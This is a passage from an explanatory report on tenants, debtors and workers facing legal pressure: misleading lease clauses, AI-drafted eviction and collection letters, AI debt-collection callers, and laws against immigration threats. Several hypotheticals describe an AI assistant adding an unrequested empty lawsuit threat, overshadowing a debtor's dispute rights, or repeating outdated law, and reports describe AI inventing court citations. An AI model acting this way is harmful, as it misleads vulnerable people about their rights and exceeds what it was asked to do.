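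A landlord's letter saying that a tenant waived her right to repairs may quote a clause she really signed, like the letter about Dana's non-compete. But in most US states, landlords have to repair defects whatever the lease says, according to Furth-Matzkin in *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable and Misleading Clauses in Consumer Contracts*, an early draft of a study of leases.

A landlord's claim that "your deposit is forfeit" is usually only partly true. If Leah moves out owing her landlord, Victor, $600 in rent and he holds a deposit of $1,800, he can keep $600 but has to return the other $1,200, unless she damaged the flat. In Massachusetts, he also has to itemise any damage he charges her for.

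Tenants can also give up their homes after a case begins. *Pathways to Eviction* (Summers and Steil, 2024) traces four routes from a court filing to a forced move, only one of which involves a trial. Some tenants lose by default, some break the terms of an earlier settlement, and some sign an agreement to move out, which the landlord's lawyer commonly drafts and the court then approves. A message urging Leah to "just sign this and the case goes away" could mislead her as badly as the first notice.

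### Invalid terms in Boston leases

A landlord who wants to know what he can demand may well paste the lease into an assistant. Furth-Matzkin's *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017) compared 70 Boston-area leases with Massachusetts law. According to Jotwell, 73% contained at least one unenforceable clause and 93% at least one misleading one. About a third had a clause meant to disclaim the landlord's duty to keep the home fit to live in. More than 80% of the leases that required a deposit in advance did not mention that the landlord owed interest on it.

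People wrote these leases years before ChatGPT existed. The sample is also small, and many of the leases came from students. But *Leases as Forms* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2021) found a similar problem in about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in Philadelphia eviction cases between 2005 and 2019. These leases were highly likely to contain unenforceable terms, and they became much more favourable to landlords over time. Leases from eviction cases may be worse than average, since they come from tenancies that went wrong.

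Hoffman and Strezhnev link the trend to cheap standard forms that many landlords shared. Such a form can spread a bad clause to thousands of homes even if no landlord intends to deceive a tenant. An AI assistant could have the same effect if it repeated a mistake in its drafts for many landlords.

In Boston, individual landlords were more likely than companies to use the invalid or misleading clauses, perhaps because they didn't know the law. But companies with their own lawyers used them too. Like an employer with a void non-compete, a landlord usually loses little by keeping such a clause.

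### How tenants respond to a void clause

Furth-Matzkin (2019) recruited 907 Massachusetts residents online for three later experiments, reported in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*. Each read and signed one of three leases for an imaginary Boston flat. One lease had a clause accepting the landlord's liability for damage caused by his negligence, one had a clause denying it, and one didn't mention it. The participants then imagined that they had complained about a leaking roof and two months later rain came through and ruined their television. The repair would cost $200. Under Massachusetts law, the landlord must pay, and a clause that denies this is void.

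In the first experiment, 397 people wrote down what they would do. In the second, 105 people said whether the landlord had to pay. They could look up the answer and earned a $2 bonus if they got it right. The third repeated the first with 405 people, but some of them, chosen at random, learned beforehand that a lease can't remove this liability.

| | Lease accepts liability | Lease is silent | Lease denies liability |
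|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the repair without asking the landlord (first experiment) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord (first experiment) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Believed the landlord had to pay (second experiment) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Would pay for the repair, not told the law (third experiment) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Would pay for the repair, told the law (third experiment) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

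Compared with a lease that was silent on liability, a void clause denying the landlord's liability raised the share of people willing to pay for the repair themselves by seven percentage points in the first experiment and nine in the third. Either gap alone could be due to chance, though their similarity is some reassurance. Furth-Matzkin emphasises a larger difference, that people were about ten times as likely to pay if the lease denied liability as if it accepted it. Part of that difference arose because the accurate clause made people less likely to pay, so the silent lease is a better baseline for the harm done by the void clause.

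The clause had a much clearer effect on what people believed. It also made them less likely to check. Of those whose lease denied liability, 57% searched online, compared with 91% of those whose lease was silent. Among those who searched after reading the void clause, 48% still got the answer wrong. Most searchers spent ten minutes or less, and they might have looked harder if their own money had been at stake.

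Telling people what the law said worked better than leaving them to search for it. Among those whose lease denied liability, the share who expected to win in court rose from 25% to 74%. They were given short, correct and free information when they needed it, which tenants rarely get. In Furth-Matzkin's earlier survey of 279 Massachusetts tenants, almost half had relied on the lease alone to learn their rights.

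No other team appears to have repeated these experiments. They also tested lease clauses rather than letters, and a letter could have a weaker or stronger effect. A tenant may distrust what her landlord writes during a dispute, but she may also find it more frightening because it sets a deadline and concerns her home.

### Leaving before a court case

Street Roots' *Evictions in Oregon hit record high* (2026) describes two tenants, Casey and Clover, who received a notice ending their lease. They contacted more than a dozen lawyers, and only one had time for a short consultation. The lawyer told them that the landlord couldn't enforce the notice and advised them to wait. Two more notices followed. The advice was evidently useful, but for several months Clover still feared coming home to find their belongings gone, and at one point kept a bag packed for the cat. Nothing suggests that an AI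 assistant drafted these notices.

Caseworkers, lawyers and advocates interviewed for the Canadian Centre for Housing Rights' *Understanding informal evictions in Toronto* described tenants who moved out when they received a notice, before the landlord had applied to the provincial tribunal for an eviction. Some of these tenants didn't know their rights, and others struggled with the language of the notice.

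National figures on such *informal evictions*, in which a landlord gets a tenant out without a court case, are uncertain. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Eviction in the United States*, Gromis and Desmond (2021) analysed a 2017 government survey of households that had recently moved out of rented homes and found 5.5 informal evictions for every formal one. An earlier survey in Milwaukee had found two. Gromis and Desmond warn that the national survey probably missed many formal evictions, partly because it excluded people who had moved into shelters. If it missed fewer informal ones, the true ratio is lower than 5.5.

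In New York City, by contrast, formal evictions outnumbered informal ones. Collyer, Friedman and Wimer (2021), in *Comparing Methods for Measuring the Prevalence of Evictions and Forced Moves*, estimated 26,000 formal evictions a year and 12,000 informal ones. The city's strong protections may encourage tenants to defend themselves in court. But the survey counted everyone who reported an eviction notice as formally evicted, including any tenant who moved out after reading a notice even if her landlord never filed a case. The number of such tenants is unclear, because the difference between the estimate of 26,000 and the 21,000 to 22,000 evictions that officials recorded is within the survey's margin of error.

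An eviction filing can also drive out a tenant who doesn't lose the case. NLIHC, a US housing charity, describes a study in which many Pennsylvania tenants felt forced to move even though they had legal help and their eviction cases ended neutrally or in their favour. In the places that Princeton's Eviction Lab tracks, landlords filed about one eviction case for every 13 renter households in 2025.

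None of this research shows how many tenants left because a letter misstated the law. An informal eviction can follow a lawful request to leave, and a tenant who is two months behind on rent may leave because she can't pay, regardless of what the letter says about changing the locks.

### Errors in AI-drafted notices

The most direct account of AI-drafted notices comes from a landlords' association, MassLandlords. In *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions*, Rau interviewed Peter Shapiro, who mediates housing disputes in Boston and advises the association's members. He said he now regularly meets landlords who have used ChatGPT to generate notices, and that the notices often lack information the law requires in a 14-day or 30-day notice. He gave no count. MassLandlords offers its members its own forms, so it has a reason to discourage them from using ChatGPT.

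The wording a notice leaves out may be what the tenant most needs to read. Victor's 14-day notice must state that Leah can keep the flat by paying within ten days. If he leaves that out, Massachusetts law gives her until her answer to the court claim is due to pay. But she won't learn about the right or the extra time from the notice, so she may spend the April rent on a moving van.

Rau also gives the example of a landlord who serves a 30-day notice in the middle of a month. If a Boston tenant without a lease pays rent on the 1st, a notice served on 15 April can't end her tenancy before the end of May. A landlord who writes "15 May" has made an ordinary arithmetic mistake that could hurt either the landlord or the tenant.

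If the tenant stays and finds a legal aid lawyer, the lawyer will probably notice the wrong date. Shapiro says legal aid staff work from checklists of such errors. The judge may then dismiss the case, and the landlord would have to start again with a new notice. At $1,800 a month, a two-month delay could cost him $3,600 in rent he may never recover. If the tenant believes the notice and leaves on 15 May, the landlord gets his flat back at least two weeks before he was entitled to it, and nobody checks the date. The rules on notices therefore penalise a careless landlord only if his tenant resists.

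Most other reports concern papers that landlords filed in court, where someone was likely to check them. Elder and Campbell's *AI and Landlords* describes a Scottish case from 2026, *Your Home Partners v Kellichan*. A landlord sued former tenants for unpaid rent in the sheriff court, although a specialist tribunal has had sole power over almost all such disputes since 2017. The landlord argued that the court could hear the case and cited decisions that AI had invented. The sheriff (the judge) refused the claim and warned that reckless use of AI could amount to contempt of court, but did not find the landlord in contempt. If the landlord had made the same mistake in a letter, the tenants would have been threatened with a case that the court had no power to hear.

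In England, the housing lawyer Giles Peaker says that errors of this kind in the property tribunal seem to come largely from landlords, which surprises him (LandlordZONE's *Landlords using AI cause tribunal hearing headaches*). His example is a dispute over insurance costs between a building's owner and people with long leases on its flats, not an eviction. The owner's side cited one real judgment that didn't support its argument and another on an unrelated subject.

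These cases came to light because a mediator, an opponent or a judge read the documents. Such accounts omit faulty notices that tenants obeyed, which may have done the most harm.

### A draft based on last year's law

Because of a recent reform in England, a landlord's letter can be wrong even though it would have been right a few months earlier. Until the end of April 2026, private landlords could use a *Section 21* notice to ask for their property back with two months' notice and without giving a reason. The Renters' Rights Act abolished these notices on 1 May (ACE Media, *One in four tenants evicted*, 2026). Landlords who had already served one had until 31 July at the latest to begin a court case. Landlords now need a reason that the law recognises, and the notice period depends on the reason.

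| What the landlord wants | Before 1 May 2026 | Since 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The flat back, with no reason | Two months' notice | Not available |
| To sell the flat | Two months' notice under Section 21 | Four months' notice, and not within the tenancy's first year |
| To evict for arrears so serious that the judge must agree | Two months' rent owed and two weeks' notice | Three months' rent owed and four weeks' notice |
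| A higher rent | A clause in the contract could provide for it | At most once a year, by a formal notice of at least two months |

In Dazed's *The final victims of no-fault evictions*, Tilly, who had rented her London flat for five and a half years, describes her shock at getting a Section 21 notice that gave her two months to leave. The old law was in its last weeks, so her landlord could still lawfully send it. If a tenant had received the same notice on 2 May, the local council could have fined the landlord up to £7,000 and the tenant could have ignored the notice, but she would have needed to know that the law had changed the day before.

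An assistant may get this wrong because decades of guides, templates and forum posts describe Section 21, and far fewer pages describe what replaced it. A landlord who asks for "a Section 21 notice" makes the mistake more likely by naming the old procedure. Tessa Shepperson, cited earlier for her advice to landlords on AI-written complaints, told LandlordZONE that an AI tool had produced an answer that rent review clauses could still be used to raise rent after 1 May. They can't, and a tenant who believed a letter based on that answer would pay more than she owed.

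Even people who follow the subject can misstate what happened. COHO, a property software company, studied 150,000 tenancies on its platform. ACE Media wrote in its press release that landlords served notice on 27% of tenants in the month before the change. According to COHO's own article, 27% was the share of departing tenants who left because of a landlord's notice, and departing tenants are a much smaller group than all tenants. An assistant that found only the press release could repeat the error to a landlord or a tenant.

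### What a small landlord needs

Victor may have a mortgage to pay, no lawyer and a tenant who has stopped answering his calls. NMHC's *What Do We Know About Evictions* argues that unpaid rent raises landlords' costs, which other renters then bear indirectly. NMHC is a trade body for apartment owners and has an obvious interest in that argument, but a landlord with one flat does lose all his rental income when his tenant stops paying. He also has to follow rules that confuse people who read about them every week. In April 2026, a reader of the landlord website Property118 asked others to explain the new English rule on arrears, unsure when the notice period began or whether late benefit payments counted.

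In Shapiro's experience, landlords concentrate on the money they are owed and overlook the procedure. An assistant could help with the procedure if it had the right rules, but a reliable form is safer than a draft from memory. MassLandlords updates its notices when the law changes, and Penn Today describes a project by Hoffman and colleagues that offers Philadelphia landlords a model lease containing only lawful terms.

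If Victor uses the right form, he can be firm without misleading Leah. He can demand the $1,800, give 16 April as the last day she can pay to save the tenancy, and say that he will file a court case after 20 April if she hasn't paid. He might hesitate to add that she doesn't have to leave until a court orders it, since she could then stay for weeks without paying. But if she has or can borrow the money, knowing that she can keep the flat by paying by 16 April gives her a reason to pay him, while a threat to change the locks would encourage her to spend the money on another flat.

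## When does pressure on a debtor become unlawful, and does AI make collection more effective?

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, the main federal law on debt collection, covers collectors of consumer debts, such as rent, medical bills and credit card balances, but not most of the businesses to which people first owed the money. If Victor hires a collection agency to write to Leah demanding the $1,800 she owes, the law applies to the agency, but it doesn't apply to Victor if he sends the same letter himself.

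Before passing the act, Congress heard that many debtors were unable to pay rather than unwilling. *Peculiarity of Language in Debt Collection* (2008), a law review article, quotes testimony from David Caplovitz, a professor who had studied defaults. He said that sudden losses of income were "by far the major reason" people fell behind.

### Whom the federal act covers

Suppose Maya, who lives in Michigan, owes her dentist $2,400 for an implant. The receptionist asks an AI assistant for a final reminder, and the draft includes the sentence "If we do not hear from you by Friday, we will begin legal proceedings." The dentist has never sued a patient and doesn't plan to. The assistant added the threat because payment demands often contain one, though the receptionist hadn't asked for it.

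If a collection agency sent that sentence on the dentist's behalf, it would break the federal act, which forbids collectors to threaten action they don't intend to take. The act doesn't cover the dentist, because he is collecting money owed to him and using his own name. It would cover him if he signed the letter with an invented name that suggested an outside collector had taken over.

Companies that buy old debts are harder to classify because the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act defines a debt collector in two ways. One definition covers businesses that collect debts for someone else, and in *Henson v. Santander Consumer USA* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company collecting debts it has bought doesn't meet it. The other covers any business whose principal purpose is collecting debts, which probably includes most specialist debt buyers.

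State law fills part of the gap. Michigan, California, Texas and Florida apply many similar rules to businesses that collect their own debts, so the dentist's empty threat may still be unlawful in Michigan. Massachusetts limits even original creditors to two calls a week. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against almost any business that sends deceptive payment demands, but Maya herself can't sue the dentist under the commission's statute.

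### What a collector may not do

The act's broadest rule bans any false, deceptive or misleading statement in collecting a debt. The ban, set out in the U.S. Code's *False or misleading representations*, covers misstating the "character, amount, or legal status" of the debt. A collector may not say that Maya will go to prison for failing to pay the dentist, or pretend to work for the government. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, repeats these bans in *False, deceptive, or misleading representations or means*, a section of Regulation F, its rules for collectors.

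A collector may threaten to sue if it has the right to sue and intends to. "We will file a claim on 1 December" can therefore be lawful from one agency and unlawful from another that never goes to court.

Within five days of first contacting Maya, the collector must also tell her how much she owes and to whom, and that she can dispute the debt. If she disputes it in writing within 30 days, the collector must stop collecting until it sends her evidence of the debt. This right matters most to people who have already paid or whom the collector has confused with someone else.

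Other rules limit contact. A collector may not normally call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., or discuss the debt with Maya's parents or colleagues. If she asks in writing for no more contact, the collector must stop, except to confirm this or to tell her about a specific step such as a lawsuit. Regulation F presumes harassment if a collector calls more than seven times in seven days about the same debt, or calls again within a week of speaking to her. It sets no such limit for emails and texts, which an AI system can write at almost no cost. However, Maya can opt out of them, and the general ban on harassment still applies.

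A debtor who wins a case under the act can recover her losses, up to $1,000 in additional damages, and her lawyer's fees. She has one year to sue.

### How a naive reader would take the letter

Most federal courts judge a collector's message by whether it would mislead the *least sophisticated consumer*, meaning a naive and trusting reader. Debtors don't have to show that the message fooled them personally, but since *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) they need to show some concrete harm to sue in federal court.

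In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a leading appeals court decision on the test, a collection agency had sent a series of computer-generated letters with a lawyer's printed signature to a woman who owed less than $10 for magazines. The lawyer had approved the standard text but had never looked at her file. The court held that the letters were misleading because an unsophisticated reader would think a lawyer had considered her case and decided to pursue it.

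The court also said the test protects collectors from bizarre readings. It assumes that even a naive reader has some basic understanding and reads the letter with some care. If Maya took "Thank you for your prompt attention" to mean that a judge had ruled against her, the collector wouldn't be liable.

Between these extremes, a letter can be deceptive if a naive reader could reasonably read it in two ways, one of them false. "Your account has entered pre-legal review" might mean only that a clerk will look at it next week, but Maya could easily think a lawsuit is coming. The federal appeals court in Chicago calls its version of this standard the *unsophisticated consumer* test. When a letter isn't plainly misleading, that court may want evidence, such as a survey, that it would mislead a significant fraction of people.

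A letter can also fail the test without containing a false sentence. Suppose an agency asks an AI assistant to make a letter to Maya more urgent, and the assistant adds "PAY WITHIN 10 DAYS" at the top. The small print still tells her that she has 30 days to dispute the debt, but she may conclude that she has to pay before she can object. Courts say such a demand *overshadows* the notice of her rights.

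The law protects Maya from false statements more than it protects the workers at Paul's bottling plant. A collector who exaggerated her debt would break the federal act, but Paul could probably legally exaggerate union dues.

### A debt too old to sue on

Suppose Maya made her last payment in June 2019. A Michigan creditor generally has six years to sue over an unpaid bill, so the deadline passed in June 2025. The dentist has since sold the debt, and in 2026 a collection agency writes to her for the buyer.

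In most states, including Michigan, a debt still exists after the time limit for suing has passed, and a collector may ask for payment. But Regulation F forbids the collector to sue or threaten to sue over it. If the collector sues anyway, Maya has to go to court and point out the debt's age. If she doesn't appear, she may lose by default.

This is a complete defence to a lawsuit if she pays nothing, but she can lose it by making a small payment. In Michigan, a part payment usually restarts the six years, because courts treat it as an admission that she owes the rest. If she sends $50 in November 2026, the buyer may be able to sue her for the other $2,350 until November 2032.

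| Wording | What Maya is likely to believe | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay $50 by Friday or we will take you to court." | She can avoid a lawsuit by paying $50. | No. The agency may not threaten to sue over this debt. |
| "Just $50 today will show good faith and help you put this behind you." | A small payment is safe. | Probably not, because it hides the risk that paying will restart the six years. |
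| "Because of the age of your debt, we will not sue you." | The agency is choosing not to sue. | Doubtful, if it doesn't mention the effect of a payment. |
| "The law no longer allows us to sue you for this debt. A payment, even a small one, could allow a lawsuit for the rest." | She can refuse to pay without being sued, and paying a little is risky. | Yes, if the amount and the rest of the letter are accurate. |

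Courts have considered letters much like the two in the middle. In *Buchanan v. Northland Group* (2015), a federal appeals court let a Michigan woman's case proceed over a letter offering to settle an old debt at a discount. The letter didn't mention that the debt was too old to sue on, or that a part payment could restart the time limit for suing. In *Pantoja v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against a collector that wrote that it "will not" sue. The court thought this made it sound as if the collector was doing the debtor a favour, when the law barred it from suing. It also objected that the letter didn't warn about the effect of a payment.

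The right wording depends on the state. New York changed its law in 2022 so that a payment no longer revives an old consumer credit debt, so a warning copied from a Michigan letter would be wrong there. In Wisconsin, the debt ends when the time limit passes. An assistant therefore needs the state and the date of the last payment to write this letter, but a collector who asks for "a friendly good-faith reminder" may not provide either.

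### AI callers at a Chinese lender

The best evidence on whether AI collects more money comes from phone calls rather than letters. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, studied a large Chinese online lender with about 10 million active users, most of them young. The lender had more than 2,000 human callers and had used AI callers since 2018. It charged most borrowers the legal maximum of 24% interest a year.

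One of the study's two comparisons used the lender's rule for assigning callers. The lender gave nearly all overdue debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left to AI callers permanently, while humans took over larger debts by the sixth day at the latest. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is probably much like one who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at 300 yuan probably comes from the callers. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity* design. About 80% of the debts just above the cutoff also began with AI callers, so the comparison mainly shows what happens when humans take over.

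For larger debts, the lender ran a randomised experiment on 147,424 borrowers who were late for the second time. AI callers phoned about half of them from the second to the fifth day, and humans then took over. Humans phoned the other half from the start.

The table shows how much of the overdue amount the lender had collected, with later payments counted at slightly less than their face value.

| Days overdue | Small debts, AI permanently | Small debts, humans from day 6 at the latest | Larger debts, AI first | Larger debts, humans throughout |
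|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

The AI callers did worse in both comparisons. In the experiment, humans closed most of the gap soon after they took over, but 0.7 percentage points remained a year later. That is only about 10 yuan ($1.50) on the average overdue amount. The borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments, with 62.7% missing the next one, compared with 60.4% of the others.

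To see whether any weak start would do such lasting damage, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced human. These borrowers also paid less at first, but the difference almost disappeared within days. Being called by a machine may therefore have a lasting effect of its own. The evidence is only suggestive, as they acknowledge, because even the weakest human callers they examined did much better than the AI.

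Promises may explain part of the gap. In the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by an AI promised to pay, compared with 65% of those called by a human. The AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while humans could also count promises to pay the next day. But among borrowers who promised to pay, 34% of those who spoke to an AI paid the same day, compared with 54% of those who spoke to a human, possibly because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

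Human callers also applied more pressure, making an average of 6.1 calls to each borrower on the second day, compared with 4.75 by the AI. At that rate, a US agency would pass Regulation F's seven-call threshold within two days.

The lender also called borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, and by the fourth day its human callers did this far more often than the AI. In April 2022 the lender stopped calling these contacts during the first four days. The AI's shortfall over those days then fell from 13.3 percentage points to 9.4. Some of the humans' advantage therefore probably came from a tactic that US law normally forbids.

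### Why current AI models may do better or worse

The AI callers were much simpler than a current assistant. They had a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. They usually asked for payment within two hours. If a borrower had no money, the AI might suggest borrowing from family or friends. If he was in hospital, the AI in the sample script expressed sympathy and asked him to pay now.

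A current language model could hold a more natural conversation, answer unusual questions and suggest a payment plan that fits the borrower's income. That would help if the older AI callers failed because they handled conversations badly. But if borrowers felt less obligation because they knew they were talking to a machine, better conversation might make little difference. The lender improved its AI five times during the study. The most effective upgrade raised collections over the first five days by three percentage points but showed no sign of reducing the lasting damage.

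The result applies even less to a letter that an AI assistant drafts and a person signs. Maya would see the dentist's name at the bottom and might feel as much obligation as if he had written it himself.

Newer research on language models mostly uses simulated negotiations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, found that the models tended to concede too much compared with human negotiators. The researchers designed a system to correct this, though debtors might have preferred the concessions. *Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, a model trained to recover more money over the long term while giving debtors a better experience. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, supported the work.

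*EmoDistill* (2026) assigns an emotional style to a model playing a creditor. Its prompt tells the model to get the debt paid in as few days as possible and never to accept the debtor's exact number, because that "shows weakness". The prompt includes the reason the payment is late, but no rule about what a creditor may lawfully say. These scenarios involve business debts, which the federal act doesn't cover, but a consumer lender could write a similar prompt.

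*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports a live test in which an improved AI agent offered instalment plans to customers with overdue personal loans. The agent raised a customer satisfaction score by 40 percentage points over the control, but the reported results don't include how much customers repaid. No published field experiment appears to test whether debtors repay more when contacted by a current language model or by a human collector.

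### Cheap calls and what regulators have done

AI callers can be worth using even if they collect less from each borrower. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted salaries, the AI callers' shortfall on debts of around 300 yuan was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, humans remained slightly more profitable when the researchers gave bigger debts more weight. The researchers did not count the costs of recruiting and managing human callers or of developing the AI.

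Low costs may therefore lead collectors to pursue small debts that they would once have ignored. Vice's *Debt Collectors Want To Use AI Chatbots To Hustle People For Money* reports that Skit.ai, which sells voice agents, claims its system could make millions of calls in a few days. The company's estimate doesn't show how many debtors would answer or pay.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A collector therefore generally needs a debtor's consent before using an AI voice to call her mobile phone, though she may have given it by putting her number on the original application. No US regulator appears to have brought a public case over the content of a language model's messages to a debtor.

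John McNamara, who helped develop Regulation F at the CFPB and now works for a company that sells AI software to collection agencies, is particularly cautious about AI voice calls. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Debt Collection*, he warns of lawsuits under the telephone act and of systems that fail to recognize the legal significance of a debtor's words. For example, if Maya says "Talk to my lawyer", a collector normally has to stop contacting her and write to the lawyer instead. An AI caller that treats this as an ordinary objection and asks again for $50 could break the law, even if it asks politely.

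AI may also help agencies catch such mistakes. McNamara says agencies could once check only a small share of their conversations, while AI could check nearly all. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) instead trains voice agents to follow the legally required procedures for collecting debts.

### Whether feeling less judged helps the debtor

Debtors may find a machine less humiliating to deal with than a person. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker tested this in *AI in Debt Collection* (2026) with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Each participant read a script of a phone call about an unpaid €89.99 bill for headphones and imagined being the debtor. A human took the call in one version and an AI assistant took it in the other, and both versions ended with an instalment plan.

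| Reaction | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Felt judged or uncomfortable | 19% | 11% |
| Felt understood and treated with empathy | 79% | 75% |
| Thought the process was fair | 90% | 87% |
| Trusted the information | 85% | 84% |
| Thought the call was efficient | 89% | 91% |

These estimates are adjusted for age, gender and country. The difference in trust could easily be due to chance, and people were equally willing to pay in both versions.

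The scripts differed in ways that could explain why people felt less judged by the AI. Only the human told the debtor that "it would have been better if you had contacted us earlier", and only the human call began with ten minutes on hold. The AI thanked the debtor for being honest. An equally tactful human might have done as well. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin collection company with an interest in the result. Participants didn't need any experience of debt collection.

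Less shame could still help someone like Maya. If she dreads a lecture, she may leave letters unopened and miss the 30 days for disputing a debt. She might be quicker to tell a machine that she has lost her job and to ask for a plan she can afford. But Goetze and colleagues found some evidence against this. People who read the human script were more likely to say the call would encourage them to seek a solution earlier next time.

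Automation also removes a limit on pressure, because human callers get tired and may feel sorry for the debtor. In the Chinese study, human callers made far fewer calls over time, while the AI kept calling people with small unpaid debts almost twice a day for nearly a year. A debtor who felt less judged in each call might still find so many calls exhausting.

A higher repayment rate isn't always good for the debtor. Among borrowers with small debts and high credit scores, the AI callers eventually collected almost as much as human callers did, perhaps because these borrowers needed only a reminder. The gap was largest among borrowers with low scores, for whom paying was probably harder. Some of them may have been better off keeping the money for rent or food, but others may have ended up with late fees and a damaged credit record because nobody persuaded them to pay in time.

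Other borrowers also have an interest in effective collection. In *Debt Collection Agencies and the Supply of Consumer Credit* (2020), Viktar Fedaseyeu found that stricter US state laws on collectors lowered recoveries on credit cards and modestly reduced the number of new credit lines. This supports letting collectors send firm and accurate demands, but not false ones.

A language model could be as persistent as the AI callers and also warm, which they were not. A kind message asking Maya for $50 to show good faith might make her feel less judged than a blunt letter saying that the law no longer allows a lawsuit and that a payment could change this. She would still be better off with the blunt letter, because paying the $50 could expose her to a lawsuit for $2,350.

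## Why does the law single out threats about immigration status?

When a collection agency lawfully threatens to sue Maya, a court can decide whether she owes the money. If the agency instead threatened to report her to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, the threatened penalty would have nothing to do with the debt.

Deportation is also far out of proportion to most disputes. Suppose a hotel in California owes Marta, a room cleaner, $1,900 in overtime. She files a claim with the state's Labor Commissioner, and the next day her manager texts her, "Drop it or I'll call ICE." The hotel risks paying the $1,900 and perhaps penalties, while Marta risks losing her job, her home and daily life with her children. She may drop the claim even if she is certain to win, because winning wouldn't protect her from deportation.

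Workers with valid papers can also be vulnerable if their permits are temporary or a relative has no papers. California's Labor Commissioner, Lilia Garcia-Brower, gave the example of a boss who answers a wage complaint by bringing up the worker's mother (Victoria, 2026, in *IE Latino Voices*).

### A lawful report and an unlawful threat

US law generally allows people to report someone they believe is in the country unlawfully, but the reason for a report can make the report illegal. In *Sure-Tan, Inc. v. NLRB* (1984), workers at a small Chicago leather business had voted for a union. The company's president, who already knew some of them lacked papers, wrote to the immigration service asking it to check on them. Officers arrested five workers, who left for Mexico the same day. The Supreme Court said reports of lawbreaking should ordinarily be encouraged, but held this one unlawful because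 the president had sent it to punish the workers for supporting the union.

A threat to report someone can be unlawful even if the report itself would be lawful. Marta's manager may be free to call ICE for an honest reason, and he can ask her to drop her overtime claim, but he can't offer not to report her in exchange for dropping it. The law professor James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to somebody else, in this case the government. If the manager cared about immigration law, he would have the same reason to report Marta whether or not she claimed her overtime.

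Federal law makes it a crime to demand money or anything else of value in return for not reporting a violation of federal law. Several states, including California, Colorado, New York and Virginia, explicitly include threats about immigration status in their extortion laws. California also punishes anyone who sends a letter that merely implies such a threat in order to extort something, even if the recipient pays nothing. These laws apply to employers, landlords and creditors, so they would cover Maya's dentist, whom the federal debt collection act does not cover.

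In California, the truth of an accusation is no defence to extortion. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), a lawyer wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley demanding money over an alleged rape and threatening to expose information about him, including on immigration and taxes. The state's Supreme Court held that the letter was extortion whether or not Flatley had done anything wrong.

Extortion law applies only if the sender wants money, property or something else of value. A manager who threatens Marta to stop her reporting a broken lift may not be demanding any of these. Retaliation laws cover more such cases.

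### What California forbids

*Labor Code section 244*, as published by Public.Law, bars an employer from reporting a worker's suspected immigration status, or threatening to, because she used her rights under the code. The section also covers reports and threats about her family, which the law firm Faegre Drinker says includes relatives as distant as cousins.

Section 1019 of the same code, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to employers and anyone else who retaliates on their behalf. It forbids them to do any of the following in retaliation:

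- ask for more or different documents than federal law requires, or reject documents that look genuine
- misuse E-Verify, the federal online system for checking whether someone may work
- make a false report to the police or a government agency, or threaten to
- contact immigration authorities, or threaten to

If Marta's manager does one of these things within 90 days of her claim, the court presumes retaliation. She can sue, and the court can suspend the hotel's business licences for up to 14 days for a first violation and up to 90 days for a third. A lawyer who takes part in the retaliation can be suspended or disbarred, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

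Section 1019 covers retaliation against workers for rights they have already used. If the manager told all the cleaners in April, before anyone had complained, how easy it would be to call ICE, he might not violate that section. *Unlawful immigration-related practices* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, gives an example from the legal charity Legal Aid at Work. A fast-food employer told workers that he would let ICE in, that he wouldn't protect them and that they should run. The workers were then afraid to claim unpaid wages.

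La Nación's *La nueva ley de California que beneficia a trabajadores inmigrantes* (2026) reports that California's governor signed AB 2495, a law to close this gap, on 29 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, employers may not do anything related to a person's perceived immigration status that "would reasonably tend to dissuade" a worker from using her rights. This wording comes from federal union law, under which courts consider how an employer's conduct would affect workers, not what the employer intended. The penalty is up to $10,000 per person for each violation, and it goes to the worker.

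The law firm Seyfarth Shaw warns in *Broader Boundaries, Greater Risks* (2026) that the new law creates risks for employers who discuss visa sponsorship or work permits with staff. The concern is reasonable, because a manager may have to ask about an expiring permit when the worker has just complained. But the manager can explain why he is asking and say that the question is unrelated to the complaint.

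California protects tenants separately. Landlords may not threaten to disclose a tenant's immigration status to make her leave, and she can use such a threat as a defence in an eviction case, according to firsttuesday Journal, a property publication. The statute in Counsel Stack's *California § 1940.35* also bars landlords from giving the authorities information about her status to harass her, retaliate against her or get the home back. A court can award her 6 to 12 times the monthly rent for such a disclosure, or $10,800 to $21,600 on a flat that rents for $1,800 a month. Landlords may check tenants' identity and finances but may not ask about their immigration status.

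### Other states and federal law

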